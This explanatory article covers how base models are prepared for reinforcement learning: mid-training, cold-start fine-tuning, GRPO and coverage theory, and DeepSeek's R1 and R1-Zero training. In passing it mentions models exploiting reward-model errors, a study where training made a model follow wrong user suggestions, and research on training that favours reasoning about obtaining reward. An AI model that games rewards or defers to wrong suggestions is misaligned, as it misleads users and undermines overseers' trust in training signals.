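# Preparing base language models for reinforcement learning: cold-start data and mid-training

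## What can be done to a base model before reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and adding it to the sequence. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of general text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards.

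In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers to problems, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made RL on mathematics and programming problems a standard part of building models that reason at length before they answer.

A developer can apply RL directly to the base model, which researchers call RL from the base model, zero RL or R1-Zero-style training. Alternatively, the developer can first prepare the model with a cold start, a short course of supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, or with mid-training, a much longer run of further pre-training on selected text. Many developers do both. Researchers disagree about whether this preparation only saves time during RL or determines which behaviours RL can bring out.

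### One problem through four stages

A single invented problem can represent the millions that a model is given. A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15. How many rolls are left? The trays held 84 rolls, so 69 are left.

In pre-training the model sees documents: web pages, program code, scientific papers. The baker may turn up in a school worksheet:

> 3\. A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 5 boxes? Answer: 30
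>
> 4\. A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many are left? Answer:

A base model that receives this text continues it. It will probably write a number, since a number is what follows "Answer:" in documents of this kind, and the number may or may not be 69. It may then carry on and invent a question 5. The quantity that training drives down is

loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

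and the sum runs over every token in the document, so the wording of the question counts just as the answer does. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published the data for every stage; pre-training there took up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This stage dominates the bill. For the institute's previous family, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts it at 90 to 95% of the computation that went into the base model.

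Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but changes the text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual blend as high-quality general text mixed with question-and-answer pairs, instructions, and material on subjects such as mathematics and code. The baker might now appear on a page that gives the question, a line break and then a full solution, and the model learns to predict all of it. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, it took about a day and a half, compared with about 44 days for pre-training.

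Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) replaces the document with a pair, a prompt and a response that the model must reproduce. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write its loss as the same sum of log-probabilities, taken over the tokens of the response only. The model reads the prompt but never has to predict it. When the aim is reasoning, the response consists of a chain of thought followed by an answer. For the baker it might run:

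> First find how many rolls there were. Seven trays of 12 make 7 × 12 = 84. The baker sold 15, so 84 − 15 = 69 remain. Check: 69 + 15 = 84, which matches. Summary: 69 rolls are left.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a similar format for its examples, with the reasoning first, then a readable summary, and special markers separating the two. DeepSeek collected only thousands of these examples. It calls a short SFT stage like this, meant to produce the starting model for RL, a cold start. SFT can also be far larger, as with the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which was trained on about 2.3 million examples.

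In RL the developer supplies the problem and a way of checking the result, and no solution to copy. The model samples several complete responses, or rollouts, and each receives a score. A verifiable reward is a score that a rule computes, for instance by matching the final answer against a known one or by running tests on a program. The rule that Ettinger and colleagues use for mathematics puts the answer into a standard form, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0. Suppose the model writes:

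> 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 79. No, 84 − 15 is 69. Answer: 69

This rollout earns 1, while one that stops at 79 earns 0. A rollout that reasons 7 × 12 = 74 and then 74 − 5 = 69 also earns 1, because its two mistakes cancel and the score depends only on the last number. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind much of this research, compares the scores of rollouts for the same prompt, and training shifts probability towards the better ones. Training therefore favours only styles of reasoning that the model has already produced on its own.

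The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through RL on about 105,000 prompts. This involved more text than the prompt count suggests, because the rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

Token counts vary considerably between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects them for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives newer counts for a 375-billion-parameter model from a university in Abu Dhabi.

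| Model | Pre-training | Mid-training, with long-context training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B (reasoning version) | 5.93 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens | 2.27 million examples | 105,000 prompts |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion tokens | 3.2 trillion tokens | 37.5 billion tokens for all post-training | none |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion tokens | 1.9 trillion tokens | 330 billion tokens | 4.7 days of training |

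The order of the stages also varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) follows the common order but adds direct preference optimization between SFT and RL, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For its largest model, the K2 Team applied RL straight after mid-training to five separate copies, each specialised in one domain, then merged the copies and did SFT last.

### Counting successes with pass@k

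A model that answers by sampling can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when *k* = 1, and at large *k* it is closer to a test of whether the model can produce a correct answer at all.

To estimate it, one samples *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the number *c* that are correct. The standard estimator is

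pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model tries the baker's problem 10 times and gets it right twice. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 56 of them avoid both correct ones, which gives 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to plug the observed accuracy into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ instead, but that yields 0.67, and on average this shortcut comes out too low. A benchmark score is the mean of the estimates over all its problems.

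The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be wide. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a study from Nvidia, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on repairs to real software. It solved 60.7% of the tasks at pass@1 and 72.2% at pass@3. They report both because earlier work found that a higher pass@k indicates more room for RL to improve a model. On problems with short numerical answers, however, pass@k also counts answers that are correct by luck, and with enough attempts even the reasoning that turned 7 × 12 into 74 will produce one.

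### Where mid-training ends and fine-tuning begins

The term "mid-training" is recent and has no precise or widely agreed definition, according to Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *OctoThinker*, who cite a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The practice is older than the term; *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that training on plain text in several stages was not a new idea. According to Tu and colleagues, Microsoft used the term in phi-3.5 for a phase that added multilingual and long documents, Yi-Lightning's developers used it for a controlled shift in the data, and OLMo 2's developers used it for a phase with a falling learning rate and a better mix of text.

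Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) also complain in *PRISM* that the term "mid-training" is used inconsistently. They distinguish three uses: extending a model's context (the length of text it can take in), training on higher-quality data in a late phase, and preparing a model for RL with instructions and chains of thought. They think these uses have since converged in practice. A second survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), uses the term to cover data quality, learning-rate schedule and context length.

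One working definition, from *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), is that mid-training uses less data than pre-training and more than whatever follows. This mostly holds within a single pipeline but fails badly across pipelines. The K2 Team's SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, about twelve times the roughly 27 billion used in the whole mid-training run in *PRISM*.

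The training objective seems a firmer criterion for telling mid-training from SFT, though it doesn't always separate them. The distinction is clear for the small OLMo 2 model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), where mid-training continues from pre-training with the saved optimizer state, and SFT then computes its loss only on the assistant's tokens. But Singhal and colleagues include records of software agents at work as about a tenth of their mid-training mix, and for those records they also compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so by this criterion that tenth is SFT. They cap the share at 10 to 15% because they worry that a larger one would amount to a very long SFT stage, which can reduce what the model later gains from RL.

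Mid-training can also disrupt the format of a model's output. Ettinger and colleagues reused SFT data in mid-training and tested whether to keep the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. With those tokens in the data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. This was mainly because the model scattered the tokens through its output and the grading program could no longer find the answers, not because the model had forgotten its arithmetic. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues removed the template from the mid-training data and left the special tokens for SFT. The K2 Team instead introduced agent records in its chat template at the start of mid-training, and its SFT stage reuses most of the settings of the last mid-training stage.

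The boundary therefore depends partly on what developers choose to call things, which matters for comparisons. "Base model" often means the model after mid-training, as it does for Olmo 3. About 8% of the Olmo 3 mid-training mix consists of reasoning traces and another 6% of instruction data, so an experiment that applies RL to this base model without SFT still starts from a model that has been trained on some 8 billion tokens of worked reasoning. The Olmo data are public, but Ettinger and colleagues object that the leading open experiments on RL with verifiable rewards have used models whose developers did not reveal their pre-training or mid-training data. Researchers who apply RL to such a model without SFT do not know what data it has already been trained on.

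### Two opposite meanings of "cold start"

The other term, "cold start", is more confusing because its two meanings contradict each other. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the cold-start data are the worked examples used for SFT, which are meant to prevent an "early unstable cold start phase" of RL from the base model. The phrase thus refers to both the problem and its remedy, and later papers use it in either sense. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies "cold-start approach" to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT. *RULE* (2025), which presents a method for making models forget chosen material, defines its cold-start setting as RL without prior fine-tuning. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), the "cold-start problem" is the poor result of applying RL directly to two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and SFT is the remedy.

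Yu and colleagues' 2026 survey uses "cold start" in DeepSeek's sense, to mean the SFT stage. So does *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search for information over many steps. About half of the papers it reviews skip this stage for simplicity. When a paper reports that a cold start helped or hurt, it helps to check whether the model saw any worked examples before its first rollout.

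### Verifiable rewards and human feedback

RL can also train models on tasks where no rule could mark an answer right or wrong, such as writing a letter of condolence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. However, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is partly why DeepSeek left neural reward models out of R1-Zero.

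Some recent training mixes the two kinds of reward. About a fifth of the RL prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 are general chat, where another language model grades the response between 0 and 1. But most research on preparing models for RL uses mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, and its conclusions may not fully apply to RLHF. A reward model can rank one poor answer above another, so it can still provide a training signal when every rollout is bad, whereas a rule that checks for correct answers gives them all zero.

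## Why does the result of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model?

In RL with verifiable rewards, a model learns only from differences in score among its own answers. If the starting model almost never solves a problem, it learns nothing from nearly all its attempts. When it does find a correct answer, training multiplies that answer's existing probability, so a very rare answer stays rare unless the multiplier is huge.

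### One GRPO update

DeepSeek introduced GRPO while training its DeepSeekMath model. It designed GRPO to use fewer computing resources than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an earlier algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares the responses within each group, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains.

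Take the baker's problem again, with a group size of 16. The model samples 16 responses, and the checking rule finds the right answer, 69, in two of them. The rewards are therefore two 1s and fourteen 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. Subtracting the mean from a response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives its advantage:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

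Here *rᵢ* is the reward of response *i*, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

The last step is easiest to follow in a simulation by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, which replaces the network with a table. Every possible response *c* to a prompt has an entry ℓ(*c*), and its probability π(*c*) is proportional to exp(ℓ(*c*)). One update changes the entry to

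ℓ(*c*) + (η/G) Σ A*ᵢ* [1 if response *i* is *c*, otherwise 0, minus π(*c*)]

where η is the learning rate, G is the group size and the sum runs over the group. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the π(*c*) terms cancel. The entry for *c* therefore moves by η/G times the total advantage of the rollouts that happened to be *c*. A response that the model did not sample keeps its old entry, though its probability can still drift because all the probabilities must add up to one.

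A language model has no such table, and all its probabilities come from the same weights. GRPO also gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. In the rollout where the model first wrote 79 and then corrected it to 69, the mistaken 79 gets the same advantage, +2.65, as the correction. To limit how much the model changes, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities and usually adds a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

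Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and mentions a proposal to remove the division, but warns that doing so reduces the weight of problems with only a few correct answers. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. Measured by the sum of the absolute advantages, the problem counts 48% as much as one solved in half its attempts with the division, and only 23% as much without it. The difference matters for a weak starting model because many of its successes will be isolated.

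### The chance of a mixed group

If all 16 responses are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the group mean (0 or 1, respectively). Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. If the algorithm includes a KL penalty, only that penalty can still change the weights, and it pulls them back towards the reference model.

So only a mixed group is useful. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one success and at least one failure is

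1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ − *p*¹⁶

| Success rate *p* | Mixed group, 16 rollouts | Mixed group, 64 rollouts | Average rollouts per mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 110 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 47% | 110 |

Raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.1 before RL begins reduces the number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group by a factor of about 50. When the success rate is very low, using larger groups doesn't reduce this number, because four times as many rollouts per group give only about four times the chance of a mixed group. The lower rows show that a starting model can also be too good for its problems. At a success rate of 0.99, it wastes as many rollouts as at 0.01, and the developer needs harder problems.

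Success rates near zero are common in practice. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains software agents, screened 3,096 tasks that required adding a feature to a program and found that 2,559 of them (83%) had no success in eight rollouts. Some of those tasks were probably within reach, since a model that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. With ordinary sampling, 25 training steps produced solutions to 33 previously unsolved tasks. A sampling scheme designed to balance exploration against efficiency produced solutions to only 15, but the resulting model scored higher on a test of feature development (42.87 against 39.78). Searching for first successes evidently has a drawback, because it uses rollouts that could have gone to problems where the model already had a mix of successes and failures.

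A run of failures can't show that a success rate is exactly zero. Even 1,000 failures in a row rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore defines a model's "effective" support for a solution by whether the solution turns up within a feasible number of samples. Effective support depends on the sampling budget and method. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very large budget, an RL run of over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Even at that scale, a response with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt would turn up only about 100 times.

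### The best possible result under a KL penalty

Suppose sampling were free and training could find the best model there is. The starting model would still matter if the objective included a KL penalty. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the standard form of this objective. For one prompt, it is

Σ π(*y*) r(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

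where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, r(*y*) is the reward for response *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model.

A short calculation gives the maximum. Define a new distribution

q(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best trained model is therefore q itself. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

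With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A β of about 0.145 gives a factor of 1,000. A model with a starting success rate of 1% then ends at 1,000 × 0.01 / (1,000 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 91%. A starting rate of 0.1% rises to about 50%, and a one-in-a-million rate rises to only about 0.1%. These are the best results that the objective allows, however long training lasts.

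However, the formula limits RL only for a given penalty β. Halving β squares the factor to a million, which raises the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 50%. As β approaches zero, any answer with a nonzero initial probability can become almost certain. Without a KL penalty, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the main obstacle is the scarcity of mixed groups.

The formula also implies that RL does not change the relative probabilities of answers that score the same. If the starting model produces sound solutions nine times as often as solutions whose mistakes cancel to give the right answer, the ideal trained model keeps that nine-to-one ratio. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this kind of combination to Bayesian updating, with the starting model supplying the prior probabilities and selection reweighting them.

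Actual updates can distort the ratio. In the table version of GRPO, the entry for a correct response rises in proportion to how often the model samples that response, so the sound solution's entry rises nine times as fast on average as the lucky one's. Without a KL penalty to restore the ratio, a common solution becomes even more common relative to an equally rewarded rare one, so two starting models with the same success rate can end up favoring different solutions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists these "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its three main ideas about how the starting point shapes RL.

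The formula treats each prompt's probabilities as separate, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts. If RL on easy problems teaches a model to check its subtraction, its success rate may also rise on a hard problem that has never produced a mixed group. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would increase the chance of a mixed group from 1.6% to 15%, and RL could then work on the hard problem directly. Because the weights are shared, training on some prompts can also make correct answers to others less likely. Neither the mixed-group calculation nor the KL formula can predict the size of these effects, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much they let a model do that it couldn't do at the start.

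### How a trait spreads during training

The same reasoning applies to habits that the reward never mentions, such as checking an answer or deferring to the user. Soubki and colleagues track these "traits" with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let T be the share of responses that show a trait, and let *s* be 1 for those responses and 0 for the others. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old responses is 1, and the trait's new share is the average of ω*s*. Subtracting the old share gives

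change in T = Cov(ω, *s*) = T(1 − T)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average of ω among responses with the trait and ω₀ the average among those without it. A trait spreads if the responses that show it gain probability faster than the rest, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. If no response shows it, T is zero and the change is zero too.

When T is small but not zero, the equation predicts that the trait can still become common, assuming its advantage affects every update. Suppose responses with the trait gain 10% on the others at each update. The trait then takes about 48 updates to go from 1% of responses to half of them, and about 145 if it starts at one in a million, so the much lower start adds only about 100 updates. In practice, a trait that rare may never be sampled. With 64 prompts and 16 rollouts each, an update uses 1,024 rollouts, and there is about an 86% chance that a one-in-a-million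 trait would not appear once in the first 145 updates. It could then spread only if learning from other responses happened to favour it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The equation's estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In a second experiment, on the internal features of a 2-billion-parameter base model, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

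This close fit shows that sampling can estimate the equation's terms well. However, the equation cannot forecast a change, because ω compares the model before and after an update and so can only be calculated once the update is done. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes. For its Beam model, Reflection tries to forecast how a behaviour will change during RL, using a related equation based on how common the behaviour is after SFT and how much reward advantage it brings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common.

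*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours the trait of reasoning about how to obtain reward. The less probable the trait is in the starting model, the less likely training is to favour it, but more varied training tasks can compensate. To offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability, the variety of tasks must be multiplied by a roughly constant factor. The post presents the application of this result to real training as a hypothesis.

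### What coverage theory proves

All these calculations depend on how much probability the starting model gives to good responses, which theorists call its coverage. Foster and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, defined as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the best KL-penalised model to its probability under the starting model. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one. For a single prompt with a 1% success rate and the factor of 1,000 used above, the coefficient is about 91.

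Foster and colleagues' main result distinguishes the number of responses that a person or program must score from the number that the model must generate. An algorithm called XPO, which is designed to find informative responses, can learn from a modest number of scores even when coverage is poor and the starting model rarely produces good answers. But they prove that every algorithm in their framework must generate a number of responses at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or exp(maximum reward/β), whichever is smaller. For mathematics problems with known answers, scoring takes almost no compute, so this lower bound applies to the step that uses most of the compute.

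The proof covers a simplified class of models in which training can only reweight the starting model's responses according to a fixed set of features. Foster and colleagues compare this to training a network's last layer with the rest frozen. RL on a full network can also change the features. Their lower bound applies to the hardest cases in this class, so a particular model may do better on a particular task.

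*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model acquires coverage. It replaces the single worst ratio with a "coverage profile". For a number N, this is the share of a good model's responses that the good model is at least N times as likely to give as the model under study, so a lower value is better. Suppose there are four problems with one correct response each, and the model under study gives those responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.000001. If the good model gives each a probability of 1, the ratios are 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000. At N = 16, three of the four ratios are at least N, so the profile is 75%. At N = 500, it is 50%.

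Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a scoring rule picks the best. In the example, the model solves 24% of the problems on average with 16 attempts per problem and 60% with 500, close to the rates expected from the profile. No such theorem links coverage to GRPO, for which Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary", citing experiments in support.

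They also prove that predicting the next token tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the training loss. One reason is that a very rare response can make the loss enormous. If a response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the true distribution and is missing from the training data, a simple model may give it zero probability. The model's KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, while its coverage profile is only 0.01%. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from.

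These results assume that the class of models can represent the true distribution of the training data, and that the data contain good responses to the task. Chen and colleagues show that if the data distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time, a shortfall of ε in the model's coverage of the data becomes an error of up to 10ε on the task. At a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation would allow an error of up to 1,000ε. Mid-training on reasoning text makes correct solutions a larger share of what the model learns to predict, so it can help in a way that a longer run on the original mix may not.

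## What did DeepSeek find with and without a cold start?

DeepSeek trained two models from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to RL, while DeepSeek-R1 had a cold start first and further stages afterwards. DeepSeek described both in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adds scores for every intermediate stage of R1's training. These scores make the case for the cold start look weaker than it did in January, at least in mathematics.

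### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the company says included a good deal of worked reasoning. For RL, DeepSeek put each problem into a fixed template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. The template required the assistant to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. DeepSeek left out advice on how to reason, such as a reminder to check the result, to see which habits would develop without it.

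Guo and colleagues used the usual verifiable reward for a correct answer and added a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between its tags. The format reward probably helped most early in training, since a group of 16 wrong answers still produces a training signal if some use the tags and others don't.

According to the supplement, the reasoning problems for RL consisted of 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

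DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The KL penalty had a coefficient β of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Under the formula for the best KL-penalised model, a β of 0.001 allows the odds of a correct answer to grow by a factor of exp(1,000), so the penalty put practically no limit on how far R1-Zero could move from V3-Base.

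### How R1-Zero changed during training

R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the preprint. The final score in the *Nature* version was 77.9%.

Longer training probably explains much of the difference. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and response length both jumped. The preprint's training curve stopped at about 8,500 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a blogger's notes on the two versions. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also rose between the versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%. But its scores did not change on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, or on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The *Nature*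 results for R1-Zero may therefore mix tests of an earlier and a later checkpoint, in which case the finished model might be better at programming than its reported scores suggest.

Most of R1-Zero's improvement came on hard problems. On the MATH dataset, it soon solved 90 to 95% of problems in the three easier levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length.

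The best-known episode from this run is what DeepSeek called the "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. In the preprint, DeepSeek presented this as evidence that RL can lead a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies on its own. But the published extract ends early in the second attempt, while the model is still repeating the same squaring steps, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped.

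For the *Nature* version, DeepSeek added counts of words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people chose the list, and the total number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues read this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. However, the responses were also growing longer, which left more room for every word, and the surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit. The counts support the claim that R1-Zero wrote more reflective text by the end, but they don't show whether this was a new habit or a result of longer responses, or whether the reflection corrected any errors.

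R1-Zero's output was hard to use. It mixed Chinese and English within a chain of thought, lacked formatting to highlight the answer, and ended with a bare result where a user would expect an explanation. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to V3-Base's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because the RL stage had covered only reasoning tasks.

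### How DeepSeek made the cold-start examples

Much of the cold-start data for R1 came from R1-Zero's answers. According to the supplement, DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning problems and sampled several R1-Zero responses to each. It kept the responses with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used software to compare mathematical expressions and applied rules to remove repetitive or mixed-language text.

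Human annotators then made the reasoning in some of the surviving R1-Zero responses more natural and conversational, and DeepSeek used their rewrites as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite the rest. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and added a short worked solution after the reasoning. Annotators checked the results again. For very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote brief chains of thought, so that the examples would not teach long reasoning where it wasn't needed.

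Programming problems required extra work because the contest websites do not publish their full tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. It then had an older model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

The cold-start examples favoured first-person reasoning that starts by understanding the problem, then works through it in detail, with reflection and verification along the way. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek calls its motivation "primarily product-driven", because users find such reasoning more engaging. It also warns that the style may lead people to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning reflects its engineers' choices and doesn't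 indicate human-like intelligence. An "aha" in R1's output is therefore much weaker evidence about the effects of RL than one in R1-Zero's.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start examples for two or three passes through the data. Guo and colleagues call the resulting checkpoint Dev1.

DeepSeek then ran RL on reasoning problems, which produced Dev2. The settings were close to those for R1-Zero, but the response limit stayed at 32,768 tokens and DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If R1 reasoned about the baker's rolls in 80 English words and 20 Chinese ones, it would earn 0.8 on top of its other rewards. A correct answer in mixed language would still earn more than a wrong one in pure English. But when all 16 answers in a group are correct and well formatted,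 their rewards differ only in language consistency, and GRPO magnifies even small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model, which it had already fine-tuned on R1's data. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during RL. With it, the language stayed consistent, AIME accuracy was about the same, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower score to make the output more readable.

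The third stage returned to supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem from the model that had just finished RL, kept the correct ones, and removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, many of them from the training data for DeepSeek-V3. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the full set, about 4.3 billion tokens, to produce Dev3. Dev3 was therefore not trained with RL itself, and the earlier stages affected it only through these examples.

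In the last stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 with RL for 1,700 steps to produce R1. DeepSeek still used rules to score the reasoning problems, and used reward models to score helpfulness and safety on general prompts. It included the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because in one experiment the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

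### What the scores reveal about the cold start

The scores below come from Guo and colleagues. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating. CNMO is the Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often another language model picks the tested model's answer over a competing one, adjusted for answer length.

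| Benchmark | R1-Zero: RL only | Dev1: cold start | Dev2: Dev1 plus RL | Dev3: V3-Base plus 800,000 examples | R1: Dev3 plus RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
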